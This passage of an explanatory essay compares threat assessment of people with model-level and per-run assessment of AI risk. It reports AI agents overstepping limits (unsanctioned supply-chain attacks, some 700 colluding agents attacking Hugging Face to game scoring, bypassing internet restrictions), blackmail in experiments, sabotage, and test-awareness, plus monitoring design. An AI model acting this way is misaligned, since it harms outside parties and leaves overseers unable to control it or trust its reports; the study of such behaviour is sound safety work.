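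British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said it looked as though OpenAI could have prevented the attack. The company replied that reporting users too readily could also do harm, for instance by sending police unannounced to the homes of distressed young people. But in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence later that month, OpenAI wrote that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would consider a referral. It added that it would have reported the account under the new rules.

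The old threshold made sense for deciding whether to arrest someone, but it was too high for deciding whether to start an inquiry. Few people type out a target and a date. The reviewers could not interview the user's relatives or check for guns, but the police could. They had already visited the family's home over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them to their owner. A referral might have brought together what OpenAI and the police each knew.

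A referral might not have stopped the attack eight months later. No one outside the company has established how many harmless users write similar things. If there are thousands, a low threshold for referral would mean police had to handle most reports with a few quiet checks, and many forces may not have the staff or training for that.

### Defining threats by belief or identity

In 2025 some American officials and campaigners proposed giving more weight to people's beliefs when defining threats. President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 on September 25, two weeks after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The memorandum directs federal task forces to investigate organized political violence and the people who fund it. It names "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among the common threads behind such violence, along with extremism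 on migration, race and gender.

Defenders argue that the order targets violence, not opinion. It cites real attacks, including Kirk's murder and the 2024 attempts on Trump's life, and investigators need to understand motives to find accomplices. Civil liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union object that millions of law-abiding people hold the views on the list, and that officials could use it to investigate protesters and charities for lawful speech.

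The same month, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organization, and its offshoot, the Oversight Project, asked the FBI to create a category called "Transgender Ideology-Inspired Violent Extremism." Supporters pointed to recent shootings by people they identified as transgender and said the category concerned a belief that justifies violence, not transgender people as such. They could also note that the FBI already sorts domestic terrorism by motive, with categories for racial and anti-government extremism. Critics replied that transgender people commit very few mass shootings, that supporters had chosen their cases selectively, and that agents would suspect people because of their identity.

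Agents can legitimately sort crimes by motive to organize investigations that have already begun, but it is dangerous to use those categories to choose whom to investigate. Selecting people for an opinion that millions share has the same flaw as selecting them for being foreign-born, as the old profile of the assassin did. If a man has photographed the back entrance of a banker's house, an agent should investigate him whether or not he hates capitalism.

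### The Secret Service in 2026

The Secret Service has kept to its older position. At a briefing on July 22, 2026, Lina Alathari, the head of its National Threat Assessment Center, said that 25 years of research had found "no one specific profile" of potential attackers (Güngör, 2026). She said the most common motive was a grievance against a person, idea or ideology, and that the agency relied increasingly on people who report worrying posts online.

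By then the agency was handling far more cases. Axios' *Secret Service threat cases soar 40%* (2026) reports roughly 10,000 in about half a year, up about 40 percent from the same period of 2025. These were not 10,000 attempted attacks, and nobody independent has audited the count. The number is clearly approximate, since the director, Sean Curran, still said about 10,000 since January in an October interview, according to STL.News' *Secret Service Faces Rising Threats and Policy Gaps* (2026). STL.News adds that the 40 percent increase applied only to people with full-time protection.

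Mental health interventions rose much faster, to ten times the number a year earlier. Axios describes these as referrals and voluntary or involuntary commitments, while ABC News' *'Off the charts'* (2026) refers only to commitments. If they all arose from the agency's threat cases, the rate per case went up about sevenfold. Agents may be doing what case management recommends and finding treatment for people they would once have interviewed and left alone. They may also be treating mental illness as a sign of danger in itself. The totals can't show which is happening, and the difference matters a great deal to people whom courts commit against their will.

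In October the U.S. Secret Service published *Preventing Targeted Workplace Violence*, its first report on the subject. It covers 50 attacks between 2016 and 2020, in which 119 people died and 128 were injured, according to The Week's *The Secret Service has a new goal*. The attacks are drawn from the 173 incidents in the agency's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023), a study based on public sources. The researchers also interviewed employers that already used threat assessment.

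ABC News' *What perpetrators of workplace violence have in common* (2026) reports that nearly all the attackers were men who acted alone. About two-thirds had faced criminal charges, and 53 percent had a history of domestic violence, compared with just over 40 percent in the larger study. Nearly three-quarters had behaved in ways that concerned other people, such as making threats or stalking someone.

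These figures would be of limited use as a profile of the violent employee, although the headline suggests reading them that way, because only 16 of the 50 attackers were working at the place they attacked. The others included former employees, customers and the partners of people who worked there. A company that compared its staff with even an accurate profile would not have checked most of the attackers.

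The finding on stress is even less useful for screening. The Week reports that 47 of the 50 had experienced a notable personal, financial or work problem within five years of the attack. Most adults have probably had at least one in a period that long. The figures on domestic violence and criminal charges are more distinctive, but without a comparison group an employer cannot use them to judge how dangerous a worker with such a record is.

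In one of the cases, in 2017, a man with a history of domestic violence entered the San Bernardino elementary school where his estranged wife taught and killed her and a student. He did not work there, so the school had no personnel file on him. Alathari's center advises employers to make it easier for staff to report stalking or threats by a partner, since the person in danger may be the only one at work who knows about them.

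## 2023 to 2026: how AI systems are judged, by model and by run

AI developers and regulators also have to judge danger before any harm occurs. They mostly rely on model-level assessment, which means judging an AI model as a type by its capabilities, training compute or average behavior in tests. But a model is a trained program that can run in thousands of copies at once, each with a different task. Many copies work as agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in many steps. A deployment trajectory is the sequence of actions that one running system takes in one setting, with its particular task, tools and permissions.

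Several investigations in 2026 examined what copies of the same model did in similar tests of their hacking skills. Some copies attacked targets outside the test, and others did not.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. A locksmith, for example, can open her neighbors' doors but is unlikely to do so uninvited.

Testers measure the two in different ways. To measure capability, they assign the goal, supply good tools and often switch off the safeguards that would block a dangerous request. A single success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure proves less, because the model might have succeeded with more time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in a summary of its research that raising the usual limit on computing during a test changes the measured capability.

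To measure a model's propensity to misbehave, testers give it opportunities to do so and count how often it takes them. The resulting rate depends on the situations they choose. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They separately examined whether the models could tell a test from real use, since a model that behaves well only in tests would produce a misleading rate.

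In April 2026 AISI reported how often models continued sabotage already under way. Of four Anthropic models, Mythos Preview did so in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 in none. AISI advised caution because the tests covered few kinds of misbehavior and models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them.

### Computing power and uses in the EU AI Act

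The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the amount of computing that went into training as a stand-in for the capability of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk.

A common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of the number:

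**training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens**

Parameters are the values that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text that the model learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold. Training one with 150 billion parameters on the same text takes about 9 × 10²⁴, which is under it, though users might hardly notice the difference.

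A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. The compute figure determines which models get closer scrutiny first, but it doesn't measure what a model tends to do.

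The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, deciding who gets credit and grading exams. These rules apply to a system because of its intended purpose, so the same model could be part of a high-risk system at an employment agency and fall outside the rules in a travel app. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage the risks of that use, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. Organizations that use the systems will have to monitor them.

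However, a category of use is still a type. It separates hiring from travel planning, but two hiring systems may treat applicants very differently. The logs and monitoring come closer to the individual case.

One of the Act's outright bans is on using an AI system to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. This closely resembles the argument against prospective profiles. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to the crime.

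### OpenAI's "Critical" level and Anthropic's system cards

OpenAI judges dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, a set of company rules first published in December 2023. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, this means the model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance.

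Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known weaknesses into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two flaws the software's makers hadn't known about.

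Outside testers found a similar improvement but clearer limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models on real software and hardware, reports that Astra outperformed Sol at every level of difficulty except the highest, where both failed every challenge. Most of the challenges rated medium or hard also went unsolved.

Mathrubhumi reports that OpenAI responded to the cyber results by delaying public access to Astra and tightening its internal controls. Both steps were reasonable for a capability that criminals might use, but the tests did not measure whether Astra would attack anything without permission.

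A system card is a document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. Anthropic's cards, such as the one for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, report on both dangerous capabilities and propensities such as deceiving users. The company uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

OpenAI also publishes system cards, and the one for Astra shows how developers measure average behavior. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehavior by Astra as by Sol. The sample is large and the result is useful to a company choosing a coding assistant, but it is weaker evidence of how the models behave in unusual situations, such as when an agent has been failing at a task for a day.

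### Ten runs out of 122

AISI tests hacking skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a challenge, such as finding protected data. In July 2026 its researchers ran seven models on two ranges, 122 times in all. They let the agents use the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, directed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. One of the project's maintainers refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

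| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 took such actions in about a fifth of its runs and Sol in about 3 percent. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap between two equally prone models, but this assumes the runs were independent, which they were not. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort. AISI identified no such actions in the other 34 runs of Mythos 5.

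The conditions varied between runs too. In some, an error in the instructions implied that the agent could not solve the challenge without going beyond it. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models toward breaking rules, but some agents broke rules even with correct instructions. OpenAI points out that the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack, but did not explain how they could use the internet.

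### Astra and Sol in simulated tests

AISI then built a simulation to study this behavior without risk to anyone. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write 100 scenarios. Most began partway through a difficult hacking challenge, after earlier attempts had failed, with internet access apparently left on. The researchers ran each scenario five times, with other AI models simulating the computers and people the agent dealt with.

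The outcome of most interest was a complete attack, in which the agent tried to deliver malicious code to a software project outside the challenge. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports complete attacks in 29.2 percent of runs for Astra, 6.3 percent for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, an older model that AISI tested on fewer scenarios.

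Some agents ran out of time at an earlier stage, so longer runs might have produced more attacks. But the figures do not measure how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to bring out the behavior and switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block it.

They also tested whether clearer instructions would help, using the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of bounds in early tests. With the usual instructions, which listed the networks the agent was allowed to attack, Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope," it did so in 4 of 49.

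The added sentence therefore cut the rate from 52 to 8 percent, a larger proportional difference than the one between Astra and Sol. This shows that the same model can be very dangerous or much less so depending on a detail its operator controls. The two comparisons use different scenarios, so they do not prove that instructions matter more than the choice of model. Four attacks in 49 runs is still a lot for an agent whose instructions plainly forbade them.

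In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked permission to take a specific action in 82 percent of runs. It always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, and in 44 percent of runs it treated this as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An operator who read the requests and answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks.

### The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face

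A much larger incident took place at OpenAI in July 2026. The company had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks, and meant to keep the agents apart. OpenAI later let two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the records.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat.

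The vast majority of the agents using the board at the time took part, so most of the other 500 had probably left or not yet arrived. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined. Refusals were rare, although at least one agent declined after describing the activity as malicious.

The agents' situation evidently mattered a great deal. Only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents found the board, and METR says that those that looked for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be exploited in the required way. An agent that reached the board found others sharing methods, asking for help and assigning work. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway to help the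 group.

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model and about 5 percent were copies of Sol. METR does not say how many copies of each model OpenAI had started, so these shares do not show that the research model was more prone to attack. The investigators received transcripts only from agents connected with the board or the attack. Like the Secret Service study of assassins, the investigation had no proper comparison group, so it could not establish how often agents with impossible tasks stayed within the rules.

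METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, and warned that the agents had made mistakes. The investigators checked what they could, but the counts are still approximate.

### Goals, pressure and apparent realism

Experiments can separate circumstances that occur together in a real incident. In 2025 Anthropic did this in *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, a model managed email at a fictional company and learned that an executive was having an affair. The researchers varied whether the model's goal conflicted with the company's plans and whether the executive intended to replace the model.

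Many models blackmailed the executive in some runs when they faced a conflict or a threat, but almost never when they faced neither. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their goals, so the rates can't be used to predict how often models would do this in ordinary office work. But because the researchers set the conditions, the comparison is good evidence that goals and threats affected what the models did.

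Apparent realism is harder to study because researchers can't be sure what a model takes to be real. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that the scenario was a test. The researchers did not assign these statements at random, so other differences between the runs might explain part of the gap.

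Astra may have reacted in the opposite way. Souly and colleagues found that it sometimes justified an attack by writing that the target was simulated, and they think this may account for some of its attacks. The justification was apparently not always sincere or accurate. Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. In one run it wrote that a string of characters had to be fake because it was 63 characters long, but the string had the correct 64.

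A model that recognizes a test may behave better or worse than it would in real use. Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, reports that Astra is remarkably aware of when it is being tested, raising concerns that it might behave well to pass OpenAI's tests.

In another group of incidents, Claude models reached the open internet during hacking tests that one outside partner had built. Anthropic found four serious cases, in which the instructions described a simulation without internet access but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The company searched a large collection of other transcripts, using Claude to review 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. Claude may have missed some, but the fact that all four cases occurred in one partner's tests suggests that the design of those tests contributed.

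Short tests can also miss behavior that develops during long tasks. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before staff used the model more widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behavior appeared only after this review, in monitored internal use. Anthropic had found it hard to test long runs on connected systems in that time.

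### Differences between models and within one

Suppose a company ran Astra and Sol 1,000 times each in AISI's simulated scenarios. At the rates AISI measured, Astra would complete an attack in 292 runs and Sol in 63. An investigator who knew only that a run contained a completed attack could guess Astra and be right about 82 percent of the time. But 708 of Astra's runs would contain no completed attack, so an investigator who assumed one in every Astra run would usually be wrong.

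The ranking of the two models can also reverse. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, cites OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also reports that Astra was much less likely than Sol to do something destructive or unauthorized in tests of web browsing and office work.

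OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its new model is safer, but its figures and AISI's could both be correct. Astra may stay within bounds more reliably than Sol in many settings but be more likely to break out when it has repeatedly failed at a hard task and the internet seems to be available. An average across settings would depend on how many of each kind the testers included.

In capability tests, the result can depend almost entirely on the choice of model. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which simulates a well-protected company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while Sol failed every time.

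The conditions favored the attackers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no security staff were there to respond, and that a setup error gave the agents more access than intended. Sol still never succeeded, which is strong evidence that the newer models are more capable. The test gives no evidence that they are more inclined to attack without permission, because AISI had instructed all three models to break into the network.

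## 2026: should AI risk be judged by the course of each deployment?

A developer could apply the reasoning of threat assessment to AI by tracking how each running agent behaves during its deployment and stepping in when it heads toward harm. One reason to do this is that copies of one model behaved very differently in the incidents of 2026. But some of the differences between models and people favor judging the type rather than the particular case.

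Apparently nobody has yet made this argument in the terms of behavioral threat assessment, so it remains untested. Several authors have come close to it by drawing on insider-threat research or criminology.

### AI agents as insiders and offenders

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) applies the methods of personnel security to AI systems. These methods include vetting people before an organization trusts them and monitoring them afterward. Testing a model roughly corresponds to vetting. Martin and Mercer note that most known human insiders, meaning people who misused access an organization had given them, became harmful only after joining. An AI system might also change after deployment because of new data, edits to its instructions or interference by an outsider.

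*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) matches misbehavior that researchers have seen in models, such as sabotage, with U.S. government definitions of insider risk. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that no test before deployment can detect an "agentic insider threat". The claim follows from the survey's definition, which covers only agents that behave correctly in tests and go wrong later, so it doesn't show how many such agents exist.

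In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) use criminology to examine 18 incidents. They attribute the agents' misconduct to failures in the controls around them rather than to "an inherent property of the agent". They draw partly on routine activity theory, the idea that a crime occurs when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had no monitor on the agents' reasoning, its isolated test environment had a way out, and Hugging Face's security system detected the intrusion but did not flag it as urgent.

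This is close to the principle that violence arises from the interaction of a person, a situation and a target. The evidence also has a familiar gap, because it lacks a comparison group of uneventful runs. Lemieux and Abouzeid studied incidents that somebody had noticed and disclosed, and they acknowledge they cannot say how common such incidents are or what causes them.

### The case for following each run

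An agent's behavior depends heavily on its task, tools and permissions. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite a hundredfold reduction when OpenAI ran its models with the software and controls that surround them in products. They also report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when researchers added signs that it was not authorized to do so. Both results come from the developers, and each involved one setting, so neither shows how well a single safeguard would work elsewhere.

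An assessment made before release cannot account for circumstances that arise afterward. A company might test an agent that only searches for flights, then give it a credit card six months later. Martin and Mercer warn that AI systems, like employees, can gradually accumulate access that nobody remembers to withdraw.

Instructions can also conflict in ways that no tester thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model working on a public benchmark. Its user had told it to post the results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them publicly. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its internet access, then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions, and OpenAI's tests had not captured workarounds like this one.

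People also have time to interrupt a long run. Each of the four serious incidents in Anthropic's hacking tests lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight, but even a much shorter warning would have been useful.

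Following the whole run matters because each step may look acceptable by itself. OpenAI now recommends asking what outcome a sequence of actions is leading toward, as well as whether each action is allowed. Fein and Vossekuil's investigators ask almost the same question when they judge whether a person is moving toward or away from an attack.

### Five questions about one running agent

Suppose an accounting firm has an AI agent match a client's payments with its invoices overnight. The agent is allowed to read the client's invoices, bank records and email, and to write a report. At 2:10 a.m. a monitor flags the agent for trying to open the payroll folder. An investigator could adapt five of the Secret Service's ten questions to this case.

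| Original question | Question about the agent | What the investigator finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Why did the subject take the action that attracted attention? | What in the task or instructions might explain the action? | Eleven payments match no invoice, and the instructions say to "account for every payment". |
| 4. Has the subject engaged in attack-related behavior? | Has the agent sought access, contacted outsiders or changed records beyond what the task requires? | After failing to open the folder, it searched old emails for a password. |
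| 7. Has the subject suffered a loss that led to desperation? | Has the agent repeatedly failed, and does it have a permitted way to stop? | It has failed six times, and the report form has no place for unexplained payments. |
| 8. Do the subject's words match his or her actions? | Does the agent's account of its work match the logs? | Its progress note omits the search for a password. |
| 10. What could make an attack more or less likely? | Which change in the task, tools or permissions would alter the risk? | The firm could let it list payments as unexplained and remove its access to email. |

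If the agent had only tried the payroll folder, the broad instruction would be enough to explain it. The search for a password and the omission from the note are more serious. The investigator pauses the run, changes the report form and removes email access before restarting. She also checks whether other agents at the firm have the same instructions.

The seventh question changes the most, because a blocked task can matter even if the agent feels nothing. Lemieux and Abouzeid rely here on the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in 1938 that people who are pressed toward a goal but lack legitimate means of reaching it may find means of their own. An agent with an impossible task is in a similar position.

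The agent's explanation needs as much checking as a human subject's. The logs of Anthropic's incidents established what the agents did, but not why. In July 2026 the company described the incidents as mainly operational failures, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, Lemieux and Abouzeid report, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief.

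An investigator should also look at the people around the agent. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compared one argument for an AI system's safety with British guidance on human insiders. The argument left out the possibility of an AI system influencing employees or helping an outsider gain access. At the accounting firm, somebody could have used one of the client's emails to plant the instruction to look for a password.

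### Copies, repeated tests and capability

The profile of the "violent employee" compared Ray Dolan, the invented mechanic, with other men, whereas a test of a model examines the same weights (the values set in training) that customers will later run. The test is more like a record of Dolan's own past behavior, which is one of the better predictors of violence. Two copies of a model can still act differently because of circumstances or chance, but they have far more in common than two men of 35.

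An operator can therefore learn a good deal from the type of model. When Anthropic repeated the situations from its incidents, newer models acted harmfully in about 30 percent of runs and Claude Mythos 5 in about 80 percent. Anyone choosing between them would want to know that before starting an agent. But 30 percent is high enough that a customer would still want to watch the newer models in similar situations.

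Testers can run the same situation thousands of times and change one detail at a time, whereas nobody could repeat Dolan's April with a different hearing date. Martin and Mercer point out that specialists still struggle to find valid early signs of a human insider threat, while models are "endlessly patient" and testers can examine them very quickly. The founders of threat assessment had too few attacks to build a formula from. AI developers can create as much data as they can afford, though the data are useful only if the tests resemble real use.

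Models also differ in capability much more than people do. Most adults could learn to fire a gun, so an investigator can seldom rule someone out as incapable of an attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on AISI's hardest simulated network. If a model cannot cause a certain kind of harm even with good tools and plenty of time, an operator has little reason to investigate whether one of its copies is about to cause it. A very capable model may need strong protection before any copy has misbehaved, because a single bad run could do so much damage.

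The moral objection to profiling is also weaker for AI. Delaying a safe model costs the developer money and deprives customers of a useful tool, but it does not put an innocent person under suspicion.

If a model can recognize tests, a verdict before release is less reliable. That seems to favor watching real use, though the model might also behave differently when it detects a monitor. In Anthropic's follow-up experiments, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Lemieux and Abouzeid also cite experiments in which penalizing a model for its visible reasoning made that reasoning harder to monitor, so a developer who trains against everything an inquiry uncovers could make the next inquiry harder.

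### Single acts and averages

Psychologists have argued about a similar question in people. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed research on personality traits and found that they poorly predicted behavior in particular situations. The correlation between trait questionnaires and what people then did was seldom much above 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in behavior.

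Seymour Epstein replied in "The Stability of Behavior" (1979) that a single act is a poor measure of a person because it depends on many passing influences. He measured the same people over many days. Measurements from one day often predicted those from another poorly, but a person's average over one set of days predicted their average over another set well.

A standard formula shows why averaging helps. If behavior on any two days has a correlation of *r*, then for averages over two sets of *n* days:

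**correlation between the averages = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

If single days correlate at 0.2, the averages over two sets of 14 days would correlate at about 0.78. Someone who is only slightly more likely than others to lose his temper on a given day will predictably lose it more often over a year.

Mischel's and Epstein's findings are compatible, and both apply to AI. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know its average behavior over millions of runs, which repeated testing can measure well. But that average is a weak guide to the one run the accounting firm needs to know about at 2:10 a.m.

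Epstein's method works only if the second set of occasions resembles the first, as it did when he compared days in the ordinary lives of the same people. A model's average over laboratory tests may not predict its average in real use, where customers give it unfamiliar tools and leave it running for days.

### One harmful run in a million

Suppose that a model causes serious harm in one run per million and that customers start 10 million runs a day. The expected number of harmful runs is:

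**10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 a day**

A model that behaves well in 99.9999 percent of 10 million daily runs would still do serious harm about 10 times a day, or 3,650 times a year. If the runs are independent, the daily number will be between 4 and 16 on about 19 days out of 20. The developer could therefore forecast the total quite well without knowing which runs to stop.

Tests before release would probably miss the problem. A tester who tried 10,000 runs under realistic conditions would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing a harmful run. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million runs without any harm. Testers can find rare behavior more quickly by provoking it, but they would not learn how often it occurs in real use.

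Assuming that harmful runs are independent is also optimistic, as the joint attack on Hugging Face showed. A model that averages 10 harmful runs a day could have none for two months and then about 600 at once, which might be much worse than the same number spread over the period.

### Ten thousand false alarms

A monitor could look for the harmful runs as they happen. Suppose it catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of harmless runs. Each day it would flag:

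- **Harmful runs:** 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- **Harmless runs:** about 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000

Only about one flagged run in 1,000 would be harmful, even though a harmful run is 990 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one. If a person spent half an hour on each flagged run, the company would need 5,000 hours of review a day, or 625 people working eight-hour shifts.

Information about the deployment can make the monitor much more useful. Suppose only 100,000 of the runs have broad permissions, but these include 8 of the 10 harmful ones. Applied only to this group, the same monitor would flag about 8 harmful runs and 100 harmless ones, so about one flagged run in 14 would be harmful. The company would miss the other two harmful runs unless it restricted or checked the remaining runs some other way.

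Weak evidence can justify pausing a program for half an hour, because a short pause usually does little harm. One exception is pausing an agent that is halfway through updating a hospital's medication records.

The inquiry has to be fast enough to prevent harm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If a critical security limit has likely been violated, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule resembles Fein and Vossekuil's advice to presume that a subject would attack once his behavior becomes serious enough.

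An hour is short compared with the 10 to 34 hours of Anthropic's incidents, but an agent can delete a database in a second. A monitor that raises the alarm afterward can only limit further damage. If nobody can undo an action, the operator has to withhold permission for it or require approval beforehand.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds 20 percent to the computing needed for the activity it covers. In August the 30-minute rule applied when models at least as capable as Sol used tools in training or tests. OpenAI then extended the rule to all of Astra's tool use, after deciding that Astra might have critical hacking capabilities. So OpenAI's judgment of a model's capabilities determined which runs received closer attention.

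### What each level can answer

The deployment setting lies between the model and the single run. It consists of the tasks, tools and permissions that an operator chooses before an agent starts.

| Level | What it can answer | What it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How much harm could it do? How does it compare with other models in the same tests? Is it fit for release? | What is one customer's agent doing now? How will the model act in situations unlike the tests? |
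| Deployment setting | Which harms do the tools and permissions make possible? Which runs need closer attention? | Has this run started to go wrong? |
| Single run | Are these actions leading toward harm? What would stop them? | How often does the model do this? Is the next version safer? |

Detailed investigations of single runs cannot show how common a behavior is. When OpenAI published six reports of misbehavior in September 2026, it cautioned that they did not show how often such incidents happen, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). The Secret Service's 83 cases had the same limitation.

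An investigator who studies one run at a time may also miss what a group of agents is doing. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, criticized developers for neglecting disasters that several models might cause together. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent left a note about a missing file. One such note looks trivial, but it matters more when hundreds of other agents start answering notes in the same place.

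### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI's July post describes a change much like the one the argument supports. The company had allowed limited, monitored internal use of a model designed for very long tasks, but paused access after the model repeatedly worked around restrictions. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep following instructions over long runs, and began monitoring whole trajectories. It gave users more ability to inspect and stop a run, then restored limited access.

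OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged what they missed to be minor. It had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since restoring access. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI was evaluating its own work, and the model does not always repeat its earlier behavior in a replay.

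The post appeared on July 20, the same day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents had been running in an evaluation without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. A company can follow trajectories carefully in some of its work and hardly at all in the rest.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes that developers have structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behavior) on their most advanced models. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, decisions by senior staff and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits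 that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's training guidelines do not cover deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi praised the guidelines but wanted OpenAI to count attempted misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Threat assessors would agree, since they treat a foiled plan as strong evidence of risk. A developer that recorded only completed harm would learn much less from its monitoring.

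Government guidance also began to focus on what agents do. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that in October three U.S. agencies published voluntary practices for training and testing. The agencies define an incident as significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that break the operator's limits or weaken human oversight. They ask operators to define each agent's permitted scope and to report near misses.

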